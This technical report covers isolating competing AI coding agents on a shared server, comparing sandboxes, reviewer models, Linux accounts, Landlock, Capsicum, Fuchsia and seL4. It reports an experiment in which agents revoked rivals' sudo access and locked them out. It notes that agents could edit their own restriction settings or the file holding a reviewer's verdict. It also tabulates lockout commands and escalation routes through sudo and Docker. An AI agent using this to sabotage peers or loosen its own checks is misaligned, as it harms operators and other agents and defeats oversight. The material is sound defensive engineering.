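Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools or MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside, and in the mode that bypasses approvals, the operator normally isn't prompted. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without one unless the operator has changed a setting. Anthropic documents stricter settings for each of these cases. Codex CLI has a flag that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, which OpenAI labels "not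 recommended". OpenAI permits its own staff to use only the two sandboxed modes, according to *Running Codex safely*.

These documents describe the sandboxes mainly in terms of files and network access. Killing a process involves neither, so a reviewer should also test whether a sandboxed command can signal a rival agent's process. The reviewer should test shared temporary directories too, because if two agents run under one account and both can write to `/tmp`, each may be able to change the other's temporary files while staying inside its sandbox.

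The way an operator installs a sandbox can also give an agent more authority. According to Google, Gemini CLI running inside a Docker container can start its own sandboxes only if the user gives it access to the host's Docker socket, the channel that controls Docker. Any command with access to this socket can normally stop other containers or take over the host. OpenClaw tells its users not to put the socket inside an agent's sandbox.

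### Why frameworks use the whole account

Framework developers had practical reasons to let agents act with the user's full authority. Compilers, version control and database clients already work under a user's account, and an agent with a shell can use them unchanged. Sandboxes break some of these tools. In Claude Code's sandbox, plain SSH and most database drivers can't connect even to permitted hosts, because they don't use the sandbox's network proxy.

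Set-up is also shorter without a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox requires two extra packages on Linux, and on recent versions of Ubuntu it may also need a change to the system's security policy. Pirch and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's rapid spread partly to its convenience and easy set-up. Nanobot's developers left its sandbox off because it worked only on Linux, and they wanted Nanobot to behave the same way on Windows and macOS.

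An agent's needs are also hard to predict. A request to fix a failing test may lead it to install a package, which needs network access that nobody thought to grant. For such cases, Claude Code can retry outside the sandbox and Gemini CLI can request extra permissions. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops halfway, and the user may respond by granting far too much.

The developer's own account may be a reasonable place to start when one developer runs one agent on a laptop, because the agent does the developer's work and the developer can watch it. Li and colleagues point out that agent builders treated the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems assume that a running program may be hostile. The assumption of cooperation fails on the example server, where each agent's task gives it a reason to interfere with the others. The operator still has to weigh the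 drawbacks of replacing the account's broad authority against the risk of a lockout.

### What approvals and written rules add

An approval prompt lets a staff member stop a destructive command before it runs. The staff member may know things a fixed rule can't take into account, such as that the Go agent is about to finish and shouldn't lose its server. But a prompt that shows only `kill 4127` doesn't show whose process that is, and a prompt for a script may show the script's name and none of its contents.

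People also stop reading permission prompts. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding agent users. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how often harm resulted. Pirch and colleagues also expect users to tire of prompts and to grant more permissions than necessary. The three agents may also work overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

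Using a model to review an agent's actions avoids reviewer fatigue. Li and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of faulty model reply, such as a dropped connection, and the products blocked the action in all ten cases. With a working model, Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. The remaining weakness is that the reviewer reads text written by the agent it judges. Codex CLI's reviewer also sees the agent's justification, and Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to. Li and colleagues did not test how easily an agent could deceive the reviewers.

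Rules in the prompt can change behaviour without enforcing anything. In one of the tests, the same model contacted an internal server in all five runs under Codex CLI, one of five under Gemini CLI and none under Claude Code. Li and colleagues think the products' different prompts and tools probably explain the difference, though they did not separate the causes. Claude Code's shell could have reached the server if the model had tried. A rule such as "leave other agents' processes alone" is worth including because it may prevent some conflicts, but it does not count as a restriction in the audit.

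### An audit of the three agents

Suppose the three agents run in Claude Code with the sandbox off, and the staff have also turned off approvals because nobody will be at the terminal. Each agent has its own account, and all three accounts are in the `docker` group so that the agents can run test databases. The clean-up service still kills any process whose ID it receives. The findings below are for the Rust agent, and the last column shows what would remain if the operator removed only `sudo`.

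| Check | Finding | Without `sudo` |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups does the account belong to? | `docker` | Root power through Docker |
| Which commands can it run as root? | All of them, through `sudo` | None directly |
| Can it signal process 4127? | Not from its own account, but yes as root | Yes, through Docker or the clean-up service |
| Which of its rivals' files can it replace? | All of them, as root | Finished builds in the shared directory; everything else through Docker |
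| Which secrets can it read? | All secrets on the server, including those in rivals' environment variables | The same, through Docker |
| Which services act on its requests? | The clean-up service, which doesn't check who is asking | The same |
| Can it change its own restrictions? | Yes, by editing Claude Code's settings file | The same |
| What can its sub-agents do? | Everything it can do | Everything it can still do |
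| What limits its use of memory and disk? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Does a stop command end its processes? | Not reliably | Not reliably |

Even without `sudo`, the Rust agent could therefore still stop the Go agent's server. The reviewer should record which group, file or service is behind each finding, so the operator knows what to change. The same checks then apply to the Go and TypeScript agents, whose accounts may have gained different rights over time.

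The reviewer should verify a refusal before reporting it as a protection. Li and colleagues obtained several false results at first. In one, a check for leftover data passed only because the agents had never downloaded any. In another, a tool printed "deleted" although the product had refused the command. To test whether the Rust agent can stop a rival's process, the reviewer can start a harmless process under the Go agent's account and have the Rust agent try to kill it, first directly and then through the clean-up service. After each attempt, the reviewer should confirm that it took place and look for the process in the server's own list. The reviewer should also have the Rust agent end one of its own processes, to confirm that the test can detect a kill.

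Audit findings apply only to the version and settings tested. Claude Code's starting approval mode, for example, changed during 2026. An update or a new group membership can also change an agent's authority without changing its list of tools. The operator should therefore repeat the audit after an upgrade and whenever someone changes the agents' accounts or the services the agents can reach.

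## Separating accounts and removing shared administrator rights

According to the audit, the Rust agent's power over process 4127 came from `sudo`, the `docker` group and the clean-up service. The operator can close all three routes with controls that Linux and cloud providers already offer. Separate accounts are the first step, but they achieve little while the agents can still act as administrator, because the kernel lets an administrator send signals to any account's processes.

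### The signal rule in three set-ups

A Linux process has several user IDs. The real ID shows which account started the process, and the kernel uses the effective ID for most permission checks. The saved ID is a copy of the effective ID, made when the program starts, which lets the program switch to another ID and back. According to the Linux manual, a process may send a signal if it meets any one of these conditions:

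- It has CAP_KILL in the target's user namespace. A user namespace is a group of processes with its own set of user IDs and its own root.
- Its real or effective ID equals the target's real or saved ID.
- The signal is SIGCONT, which resumes a paused process, and both processes belong to the same session, usually meaning that they started from the same login.

The table shows how the rule applies when the Rust agent tries to stop process 4127. In the last row, the agent types `sudo kill 4127`, so `kill` runs as root.

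| Set-up | Sender's real and effective IDs | Target's real and saved IDs | CAP_KILL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared account | 1000 | 1000 | No | Allowed, because the IDs match |
| Separate accounts | 1002 | 1001 | No | Refused |
| Separate accounts, all with `sudo` | 0 | 1001 | Yes | Allowed, because of CAP_KILL |

In the last set-up, the kernel refuses the signal if the agent leaves out `sudo`. Separate accounts therefore still prevent some accidents, such as a script that tries to kill every process called `server`, but they don't stop an agent that deliberately uses `sudo` to kill a rival's process.

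A set-user-ID program can also accidentally let one agent act under another's ID, because it runs with the effective ID of the file's owner, whoever starts it. If the Go agent compiled a process manager, marked it set-user-ID and let others run it, the Rust agent could use it to stop process 4127. The command `find / -perm -4000` lists such programs.

The SIGCONT condition matters if the supervisor pauses agents while the staff settle a dispute. If all three agents share a session, the Rust agent can resume a Go agent process that the supervisor has paused. The supervisor can prevent this by starting each agent in its own session.

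### Why separate machines and accounts did not prevent lockouts

The lockouts in Anthropic's rival-migration experiment fit the last row of the table. Anthropic doesn't specify the agents' permissions, but Mythos Preview's reasoning about revoking two rivals' `sudo` access suggests the agents had separate accounts on the shared machine and could each become root.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, but this protected only what ran on that machine. The backend they were fighting over was on a fourth virtual machine, along with the accounts they used to reach it. Once two agents become root on the same machine, the kernel gives both the same permissions, whichever accounts they started from.

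When agents had equal administrator rights, the advantage went to whichever acted first, because an agent that removed its rivals' rights also removed their means of restoring them.

### Process namespaces, containers and virtual machines

Once the agents have lost root, the operator can add barriers in case an account rule fails. One is a process-ID namespace, which gives a group of processes its own numbering. According to the Linux manual page *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process can signal only processes in its own namespace and in those nested inside it. If each agent has its own namespace, the Go agent's test server might be process 4127 to the supervisor and process 12 to the Go agent. The Rust agent's namespace would have no number for it. If the Rust agent ran `kill 4127`, the command would fail or signal one of its own processes.

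The supervisor, in the outer namespace, can still signal the agents' processes if the usual rule allows it. It can also reliably stop an agent by killing the first process in the agent's namespace, because the kernel then kills all the others there, including background scripts that the agent's own stop command might miss. Processes inside the namespace can't kill that first process, even as root, and no process can move to an outer namespace.

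Each namespace also needs a fresh copy of `/proc`, the directory where Linux lists running processes. With the server's original copy, the Rust agent could still see its rivals' processes, though it couldn't signal them.

A process-ID namespace doesn't protect files. If the Rust agent still had root access to the server's disk, it could add a scheduled job to `/etc/cron.d` that runs `kill 4127`. The server's scheduler runs outside the namespace and would execute that command as root.

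A container combines a process-ID namespace with a separate view of the files, so root inside an ordinary container can lock the container's own accounts but can't see the server's account files. Under Docker's default settings, root inside a container has the same user ID as root outside and keeps CAP_KILL. It still can't signal rival agents' processes because it can't see them, but the option `--pid=host` removes that protection.

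Rootless containers add a user namespace, which maps root inside the container to an ordinary ID outside. The agent can then install packages as root in its container, but its CAP_KILL doesn't apply to processes outside. Each agent needs its own range of outside IDs, since agents that shared an ID could signal each other's processes. Rootless containers don't require membership of the `docker` group, so the three agents could leave the group and still run their test databases.

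All containers on a server share its kernel, so a serious kernel bug could let an agent escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that breaks it must still get past the software that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines use more memory and need more administration. On the example server, the operator could move each agent's development work to its own virtual machine, but the production backend would still need a shared machine and a controlled way to change it.

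### Landlock's limit on signals

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself and everything it starts afterwards. The process needs no administrator rights to do this, and it can't remove the restrictions later. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes the restricted group of processes as a domain, which can contain smaller domains.

Landlock originally did not restrict signals, so a sandboxed process could send SIGKILL to processes outside its sandbox. Fahimi (2024) proposed adding restrictions, which first appeared in Linux 6.12 with version 6 of Landlock's interface. A process under this restriction can signal only processes in its own domain or in domains nested inside it.

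If the supervisor starts each agent in a separate domain with the restriction on, the Rust agent can't signal process 4127, even if both agents run under one account. The supervisor is outside the domains and can still stop any of them. If the supervisor put all three agents in one domain, they could still kill each other.

A sub-agent in its own nested Landlock domain can't kill its parent's processes, but the parent can still stop the sub-agent. Landlock allows up to 16 layers of restrictions, which limits how deeply agents can nest sub-agents this way.

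Landlock allows no exceptions to the signal restriction, so an operator can't add a rule that lets the Rust agent stop one particular process in the Go agent's domain. Landlock's rules can refer to files, network ports, Linux capabilities and types of namespace, but none can refer to a process. The kernel developers have left open the possibility of exceptions for particular signals or targets. Until those exist, an agent with a good reason to stop a process outside its domain must ask a program that isn't under the restriction to do it.

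That workaround is also a weakness, because the clean-up service runs outside the Rust agent's domain and Landlock doesn't stop it from killing process 4127 at the agent's request. Docker presents the same problem. Landlock can block connections to local sockets that have a file name, including Docker's, from interface version 9, but removing the agent from the `docker` group is simpler.

Landlock can't make a shared account safe. According to Salaün, it can't yet restrict `chmod`, the system call that changes a file's permissions. If the agents share an account, the kernel treats the Rust agent as the owner of the Go agent's files, so the Rust agent could make them unreadable without opening them. The kernel would block this if the agents had separate accounts.

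An ordinary process must set the `no_new_privs` flag before it can use Landlock. The flag prevents the process and its descendants from gaining extra privileges through set-user-ID programs such as `sudo`, so `sudo` no longer works for the agent. A supervisor that runs as root can turn on Landlock without the flag, but Salaün warns that set-user-ID programs could then become confused deputies, running with high privileges under restrictions they don't expect. The supervisor should always set the flag for the agents.

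Version 12 of the interface, which is very recent, adds a way to deny Linux capabilities, including CAP_KILL, regardless of how a process obtained them. The June 2026 edition of Salaün's documentation stopped at version 10, and the October edition describes version 12.

Salaün advises programs to check the kernel's Landlock version and apply whichever restrictions it supports. This makes sense for a document viewer, because a partial sandbox is better than none. But if the example server had an older kernel, the agents would start without the signal restriction, and the operator might not notice. The supervisor should refuse to start them if the kernel doesn't support that restriction.

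### A pidfd names a process but grants no right to stop it

A Linux pidfd is a file descriptor that refers to one process. It looks much like a capability because a program can hold it, pass it to another program and use it to send signals to that process.

The kernel developers introduced pidfds because Linux reuses process numbers. *Rethinking race-free process signaling* (Corbet, 2019) explains that most systems at the time limited process numbers to 32,768, which a busy system could run through quickly. If the supervisor decides to stop process 4127, but that process ends first and Linux gives its number to a new process started by the TypeScript agent, the supervisor will kill the wrong process. With a pidfd, the signal either goes to the intended process or fails.

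The kernel still applies the account rule when a program uses a pidfd. The Linux manual page *pidfd_send_signal(2)* lists an error for callers that lack permission to signal the target. A program can get a pidfd by passing a process number to `pidfd_open`, and the manual page *pidfd_open(2)* lists no permission error for that call. The Rust agent could therefore get a pidfd for process 4127 if the process is visible to it, but it couldn't use the pidfd to kill the process if the agents have separate accounts.

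Jonathon Kowalski, who was writing a process supervisor, asked on a kernel mailing list why permission was not attached to the pidfd. He wanted to let a third process do the killing by handing it a pidfd. Without that, he saw little benefit in pidfds beyond avoiding process ID reuse.

In a comment on Corbet's article, a reader called luto wrote that rights over processes make sense on some systems, but that on Unix-like ones a process can gain privileges by running a set-user-ID program. A right to kill a harmless process could then become a right to kill a privileged one. Kowalski replied that Linux could attach the right only when the program that opened the pidfd had CAP_KILL, or when the target process couldn't gain privileges. The program that received the pidfd would not need CAP_KILL itself.

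Pidfds are still worth using in the supervisor. It should request one when it creates each process, because looking up a pidfd by process number later leaves a short interval in which the number might be reassigned to another process. On capability-based systems, a reference to a process can itself grant the right to stop it.

### How one account locks out another

The signal controls don't stop an agent with root from editing the files that control logins. The Rust agent could lock an account called `go-agent` out of a typical Linux server in the following ways, which include the kinds of lockout Anthropic observed and some related ones.

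| Action | Command or change | File affected | Result for the Go agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove administrator rights | `gpasswd -d go-agent sudo` | `/etc/group` | No `sudo` after the next login, unless another rule grants it |
| Lock the password | `passwd -l go-agent` | `/etc/shadow` | Password login fails, but an SSH key may still work |
| Expire the account | `usermod --expiredate 1 go-agent` | `/etc/shadow` | Password and key logins normally both fail |
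| Replace the login shell | `usermod -s /usr/sbin/nologin go-agent` | `/etc/passwd` | The session closes as soon as it opens |
| Deny SSH access | Add `DenyUsers go-agent` | `/etc/ssh/sshd_config` | SSH refuses the account once the service reloads |
| Delete the SSH key | Edit the list of accepted keys | `authorized_keys` in the Go agent's home directory | Key login fails |
| Block ordinary logins | Create the file | `/etc/nologin` | Every account except root is normally refused |

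The last row would also shut out the staff's administrator account, since it is an ordinary account that uses `sudo`.

Normally only root can make these changes, except that the Go agent's own account can also edit its list of keys. But several roles amount to root. Members of the `sudo` group on Debian and Ubuntu, or the `wheel` group on Red Hat systems, can usually run any command as root. The Linux capability CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets a process ignore file permissions, so a process that has it can rewrite `/etc/shadow`. An operator who grants it so that an agent can read protected logs also lets that agent lock accounts. Adding the agent to a group that can read the logs would be safer.

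Running programs keep the groups they started with, so a victim with an open session may still be able to use `sudo` for a while after losing its group membership. This can help with recovery, but for the same reason, removing an aggressive agent from the `sudo` group may not stop it at once. The supervisor should also end the agent's processes.

### Why a broad sudo rule amounts to full control

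A typical rule for an unattended agent is `rust-agent ALL=(ALL) NOPASSWD: ALL`, which lets it run any command as any user without a password. The `sudo` manual warns against excluding dangerous commands, such as `passwd` and `usermod`, from a rule like this, because a user can copy an excluded program to another name and run the copy. The agent could also open `/etc/shadow` in an editor.

A short list of allowed commands is safer, but each command needs checking because many ordinary programs can start others. An agent allowed to run the editor `vim` as root can open a root shell from inside it, and `find` can run a command on each file it finds. Package managers run installation scripts as root, so an agent that can install any package can run any script as root. Even letting the Rust agent restart only its own service is unsafe if the service runs as root and the agent can edit the service's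 program file.

The three agents need very little administrator access. An ordinary account can use port 8080, start and stop its own test server, and run a rootless container. Group membership can give it access to the shared log. The operator can therefore remove all of the agents' `sudo` rules and deal with the few remaining needs one at a time.

### A small service for account changes

Agents may still need to change their own accounts, for example to replace an SSH key. Linux's `passwd` command is a model for this, since it runs as root but lets an ordinary user change only their own password. This approach relies on the set-user-ID mechanism, so it won't work for agents started with `no_new_privs`. A service that the system starts separately avoids that problem because it has its own privileges and the agents only send it requests.

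Suppose the Rust agent asks such a service to replace its key. The service proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the kernel which user ID sent the request, and ignores any name in the message.
2. It finds that ID 1002 belongs to `rust-agent`.
3. It checks that the request is one of the few it accepts and that the new key has the right form.
4. It replaces the key for `rust-agent` and logs the change.

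The request has no field for a target account, so the Rust agent can't specify the Go agent's account. If the service later needs such a field, perhaps because agents create test accounts, it should keep its own record of which agent created each account and refuse requests that target an account the requesting agent didn't create. It should have no command for locking another agent's account, because the supervisor or the staff should decide whether to suspend an agent.

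Such a service can still be tricked into misusing its privileges, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Suppose it runs as root and writes the new key to a file in the Rust agent's home directory. The Rust agent could first replace that file with a symbolic link to the Go agent's key list. The service would then follow the link and overwrite the Go agent's keys. To prevent this, the operator can have SSH read key lists from a directory that only root can change.

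The clean-up service needs a similar repair. It should refuse any request whose sender does not own the process. On recent kernels it can also receive a pidfd for the sender. *what is a pidfd*, a guide for programmers, notes that a sender with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can name another process instead of itself, so the service can trust the sender information it receives only if the agents lack that capability.

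### The same limits in the cloud

An agent with cloud permissions can disable its rivals without logging in to their machine. If it can stop the virtual server, it can end all three agents' work at once. It could also block remote logins by editing the cloud firewall, or deactivate a rival's access key.

Suppose the example server runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and has a role, which is a cloud identity with its own permissions. By default, any process on the server can fetch the role's credentials from a local network address, so the three agents would share one cloud identity even with separate Linux accounts. AWS documents a firewall rule that blocks this address for chosen Linux accounts. The operator can apply the rule to all three agents and have the supervisor give each one temporary credentials for its own role.

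AWS also lets an operator set a permissions boundary, which limits what a user or role may do. The boundary doesn't grant any permissions by itself. In general, an action goes ahead only if both the agent's own policy and its boundary allow it.

If the Rust agent has to create roles for its test programs, it could create an administrator role and then use it unless the operator limits the permissions new roles can have. The operator can require every role the agent creates to have a specified permissions boundary. The agent must also be unable to remove boundaries or edit the policy that defines them, and it should be able to change or use only the roles it created.

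A policy attached to a resource, such as a storage area, can sometimes give a user access that the user's permissions boundary does not include. An explicit denial overrides any permission, so the operator should explicitly deny actions such as stopping the server or disabling another agent's key.

The operator can also set service control policies for a group of AWS accounts. These limit all users and roles in a member account, including its root user. They don't limit the management account that controls the group, so no agent should have credentials for that account.

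### A recovery account that no agent can alter

An agent with root access can lock out the staff as well as rival agents, so the staff need a recovery account with the cloud provider. A service control policy should stop the agents' roles from changing this account. The staff should keep its credentials off the server and out of the agents' repository, email and password store.

The recovery account needs enough permissions to repair a server that nobody can log in to. On AWS, the staff could use it to stop the server, attach its disk to another machine, correct the account files and put the disk back. The customers' backend would be offline during the repair. AWS also offers a serial console that works without SSH, but logging in requires a working password on the server, which an agent with root could have changed.

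Restoring the login files may not be enough, because an agent with root could have altered the kernel or left a scheduled job that locks the accounts again. After such a lockout, the staff should rebuild the server from a clean image and check the agents' work before restoring it from the repository. If the agents never had root, a lockout is less likely, and the staff can usually repair the damage from their ordinary administrator account.

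### What separation can't divide

Some work requires administrator rights over the whole machine. Suppose the Go and Rust agents each had to upgrade the server's database and adjust the kernel's network settings. If both had root, they could lock each other out, even if they started from separate accounts. Linux capabilities wouldn't help much, because the one that covers network settings lets an agent reconfigure the network for everyone.

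The operator could give each agent its own machine, or let a service carry out a few approved changes. The service can reject requests to lock an account, but it can't satisfy two agents that need different versions of the same database on one machine, so someone has to choose between them.

Accounts are also a crude way to share control over processes. If the staff wanted to let the TypeScript agent stop one of the Go agent's stuck jobs, giving it either the Go agent's account or CAP_KILL would grant far more power than it needs. Linux has no permission for stopping only that job, so the staff would have to write another small service to allow it.

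## Making the power to stop a process a right that must be held

On Linux, a pidfd identifies a process but doesn't carry the right to stop it. FreeBSD, Google's Fuchsia operating system and the seL4 kernel make the power to stop a process part of the reference to it. FreeBSD is a Unix-like system whose Capsicum features add capabilities to ordinary file descriptors. The Fuchsia and seL4 kernels have no user accounts, so programs there can't gain power over each other by sharing one.

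### Process descriptors on FreeBSD

A FreeBSD process gives up much of its ambient authority by calling `cap_enter`, which puts it into capability mode. *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, explains that such a process can no longer use global namespaces, which are sets of names shared by every program on the machine, such as process numbers, absolute file paths and network addresses. Everything the process starts inherits the mode, and nothing can switch it off. The mode applies to root's processes too, and a process in it can't gain privileges through set-user-ID programs such as `sudo`.

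Without process numbers, a program needs another way to refer to the processes it starts. The `pdfork` call creates a child process and gives the parent a process descriptor, a file descriptor that refers to the child. The parent can then send the child a signal by passing the descriptor to `pdkill`. According to FreeBSD's *PDFORK(2)* manual page, `pdkill` fails if the descriptor lacks the CAP_PDKILL right. Unlike Linux's similarly named CAP_KILL, CAP_PDKILL belongs to one descriptor and so covers only one process.

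Suppose the Go agent starts its test server with `pdfork`, and the Rust agent, also in capability mode, wants to stop it. The result depends on how the Rust agent tries:

- If it uses the process number, as in `kill 4127`, the call fails with ECAPMODE, the error for actions that capability mode forbids.
- If it guesses a descriptor number, it reaches nothing or something of its own, because each process has its own table of descriptors.
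- If it has a descriptor for the process without CAP_PDKILL, `pdkill` fails with ENOTCAPABLE.

*A Taste of Capsicum*, a shorter version of the Capsicum paper, explains that the separate error codes help developers see which rights a program lacks. A reviewer could also search a trace of the Rust agent's system calls for ECAPMODE to see whether it tried to signal a rival.

Capability mode protects process 4127 only from programs running in that mode. Any other program can still use process numbers, so the supervisor must put each agent into capability mode before the agent runs anything. Many development tools need changes to work in this mode. The account rule still applies, because the manual describes `pdkill` as functionally identical to `kill` except that it takes a descriptor. The supervisor therefore needs root or a matching account as well as the descriptor.

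A program can make a copy of a descriptor with fewer rights, but it can't add rights to a copy. A monitoring program could use a copy without CAP_PDKILL to learn when an agent ends, without being able to signal it. Programs can send descriptors to each other over a local socket, and a child process inherits its parent's descriptors. If the supervisor starts the Go, Rust and TypeScript agents in that order, the Rust agent inherits the descriptor for the Go agent, and the TypeScript agent inherits the descriptors for both. The supervisor can prevent this with the flag PD_CLOEXEC, which makes the kernel close the inherited copies when the child loads its own program.

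### When the last descriptor closes

If a process is still running when its last descriptor closes, the kernel sends it SIGKILL. Watson and colleagues wanted an application split into several processes to behave like a single process, so that a crash or Ctrl-C would end every part of it.

This behaviour is risky for the three agents. Suppose the supervisor holds the only descriptor for each agent and then crashes. The kernel closes the supervisor's descriptors, as it does for any process that ends, which kills all three agents. Their test servers end too, because each agent held the last descriptor for its own server. An agent that could crash the supervisor, perhaps with a malformed request, could therefore disable all three agents at once, including itself.

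FreeBSD's PD_DAEMON flag lets a process keep running after its last descriptor closes. A restarted supervisor would then have no descriptors for the agents and would have to find them by process number. FreeBSD doesn't reuse a process's number while a descriptor for it is open, but that protection ends when the last one closes. The flag also isn't available in capability mode, so the supervisor has to start the agents from outside that mode.

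Alternatively, a second, very simple program can keep a copy of each descriptor and return the copies to the supervisor after a crash. The copies must include CAP_PDKILL because the supervisor couldn't add it back later, so the operator must trust the second program as much as the supervisor. An operator who doesn't want agents to run unsupervised might prefer to let them die with the supervisor, in which case the agents should save their work often.

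The supervisor shouldn't rely on closing a descriptor to stop an agent, since another process may hold a copy. Watson and colleagues note that processes can also survive by holding descriptors for each other in a cycle. `pdkill` stops the process in both cases.

### Handles and jobs in Fuchsia

A Fuchsia program refers to a process through a handle, a reference that carries a set of rights. Processes belong to jobs, and a job can contain other jobs, so all the processes on a machine form a tree. A program with a suitable handle to a job can create a process in it and receives a handle to the new process. By default, this handle includes the right to destroy the process.

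Fuchsia's *zx_task_kill* documentation (2023) says that a caller needs a handle with the destroy right to kill a process or job. Killing a job also kills everything below it in the tree, and nobody can create new processes in that job afterwards. The supervisor can therefore stop the Go agent, its sub-agents and its test server in one step if they all belong to one job. Killing only the agent's process would leave the test server running, because the server belongs to the job, not to the process that started it.

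A program can remove rights when it duplicates or replaces a handle. Fuchsia has separate rights for duplicating a handle and for transferring it to another process. If the supervisor removes both, the recipient can use the handle but can't pass it on. A handle meant only for monitoring should also lack the write right, which lets the holder suspend the process or alter its memory.

If the Rust agent has no handle to process 4127, it cannot pass one to `zx_task_kill`. An invented handle value normally returns ZX_ERR_BAD_HANDLE, and a real handle without the destroy right returns ZX_ERR_ACCESS_DENIED. If a kill succeeds, the killed process's return code shows that a program used this call, but not which program. The supervisor should therefore record which program receives each handle.

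### How a shared parent job exposes every agent

Suppose the supervisor puts all three agents in one job and gives each a handle to it so they can start test servers. If the handle includes the destroy right, the Rust agent can kill the whole job. That would end the Rust agent too, so it might never do this on purpose, but it could do it by accident with a careless clean-up command.

The right to enumerate a job's children makes a more selective attack possible:

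1. The Rust agent asks the kernel for the IDs of the processes in the shared job.
2. It passes the Go agent's ID to `zx_object_get_child` and receives a handle to the Go agent's process.
3. It calls `zx_task_kill` on the new handle.

The new handle can have any right that the job handle has, but no others. Without the destroy right, the last step fails, though an agent with the write right could still suspend its rival. A reviewer who searched the Rust agent's handles before the attack would find none to the Go agent's process, so the reviewer should treat a job handle with the enumerate right as a handle to everything below that job.

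The supervisor can avoid the problem by creating a separate job for each agent under a top job that only the supervisor can reach. The Rust agent then receives a handle to its own job, which lets it start, list and kill its own processes. Fuchsia has no call that turns a handle to a job into a handle to its parent.

### Thread capabilities in seL4

seL4 manages threads, the sequences of instructions that a process runs. Each thread has a control block, the kernel object that records its state, and a program needs a capability to that object to suspend the thread. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, state the general rule: a thread has no authority beyond the capabilities it possesses.

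The *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) explains that a program creates a thread's control block from memory for which it has a capability, and receives full authority over that block. The new thread is inactive until its creator gives it a table of capabilities and an address space, sets its first instruction, and starts it. The supervisor can therefore decide, before the Rust agent runs, which objects the agent will be able to use.

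The holder of a thread capability can copy it into another program's table or, over a suitable channel, send it in a message, but can't weaken it. In the manual for version 15, from March 2026, only capabilities for message endpoints, notifications, memory pages and replies have access rights, so every copy of a thread capability gives complete control of the thread. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 API Reference* shows that the holder can suspend and resume the thread, overwrite its registers and replace its capability table.

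seL4 once had weaker thread capabilities. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), report that rights such as read-only access to a thread had led to access violations, and that the developers removed them. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announces a newer version with breaking changes, so a designer should check the point again in the manual for the version in use.

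If the Rust agent tries to use an empty slot, it only gets an error. If it gives an address that the kernel can't resolve to a slot, the kernel can pause the agent's thread and send a fault message to a handler the supervisor chose. The supervisor could then log the attempt and decide whether to let the agent continue. If the thread has no handler, it stays paused.

A reviewer should also check memory capabilities. In seL4, the holder of the original capability to a region of memory can use the revoke operation to destroy every object made from that memory, including thread control blocks. If the Rust agent had supplied the memory for the Go agent's threads, it could end those threads without a thread capability.

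seL4 also suspends a thread when the last capability to its control block disappears. Unlike on FreeBSD, a crash of the supervisor doesn't delete its capabilities. The agents would be at risk later, if a recovery program cleared away the crashed supervisor and its capability table.

### Offering "restart" without "stop"

Because thread capabilities are all or nothing, a designer who wants to grant a narrower power has to put a program between the agent and the capability. Suppose the three agents share a test database that sometimes hangs. Any agent should be able to restart it, but none should be able to leave it stopped.

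The supervisor gives a small restart server the capability to the database's thread. It gives each agent a send-only capability to an endpoint, an object through which threads exchange messages. Each agent's capability carries a different badge, a number that the kernel delivers with every message and that the agent can't change. A request from the Rust agent then works as follows:

1. The agent sends a message through its endpoint capability.
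2. The restart server reads the badge and finds that the message came from the Rust agent.
3. It checks that the database has stopped responding and that nobody has restarted it in the last ten minutes.
4. It suspends the database's thread, restores its starting memory and registers, and resumes it.

The server has no command for stopping the database, so the agent cannot request a stop. Without the checks in step 3, an agent could in effect stop the database by restarting it every few seconds. The server could fail between suspending the thread and resuming it, so the supervisor should monitor both programs. A database with several threads would require a capability for each thread.

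This resembles the account service that replaces an agent's SSH key on Linux, but on seL4 the agent has no root account or process number that would let it bypass the server.

### What seL4's integrity proof guarantees

Sewell and colleagues proved that seL4 enforces limits of this kind, and checked the proof by computer. The proof starts from a policy that groups the objects on the machine into components and lists what each component may do to the others. For the example server, the components could be the three agents, the supervisor and the channels between them.

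The proof concerns a policy *p*, the state of the machine *s* before a component calls the kernel, and the state *s′* afterwards. It uses two conditions:

- *Refines(p, s)* means that *p* lists all the authority that exists in state *s*, and that *p* is well formed for the component making the call.
- *Integrity(p, s, s′)* means that *p* permits that component to make every change between *s* and *s′*.

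The two theorems then are:

*Refines(p, s)* ⇒ *Integrity(p, s, s′)*

*Refines(p, s)* ⇒ *Refines(p, s′)*

Suppose the policy gives the Rust agent no authority over the Go agent. Suspending one of the Go agent's threads would change that thread's control block, so the integrity theorem rules it out. The other theorem, which Sewell and colleagues call authority confinement, rules out any call that would give the Rust agent authority the policy doesn't list. Because the policy still holds after each call, the same argument applies to every later call.

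The theorems don't cover the supervisor's own actions. *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) says that a policy isn't well formed for a component that has control over another, and that a thread capability counts as control. The supervisor has such capabilities for all three agents, so someone has to verify its code separately. Sewell and colleagues treat a small trusted component in their example this way, applying the theorems only while other components are acting.

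The supervisor should put capabilities directly into the Rust agent's table before starting it, rather than send them over a channel. If a channel lets a sender attach capabilities to messages, the proof requires the policy to treat the components at its two ends as controlling each other. With such a channel between them, the agent would count as controlling the supervisor, and the theorems would no longer cover the agent.

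The policy also has to be right. If it lets the Rust agent send messages to the Go agent, the theorems don't rule out misleading ones.

#### Assumptions and supported hardware

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs. The hardware must work as the model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and so must the handling of the processor's caches. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly, since they could otherwise overwrite the kernel.

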